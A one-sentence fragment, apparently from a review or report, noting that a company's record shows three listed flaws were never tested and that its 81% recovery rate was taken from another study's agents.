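The company's record shows that it has not tested three of the listed flaws and that it took the 81% recovery rate from another study's agents.
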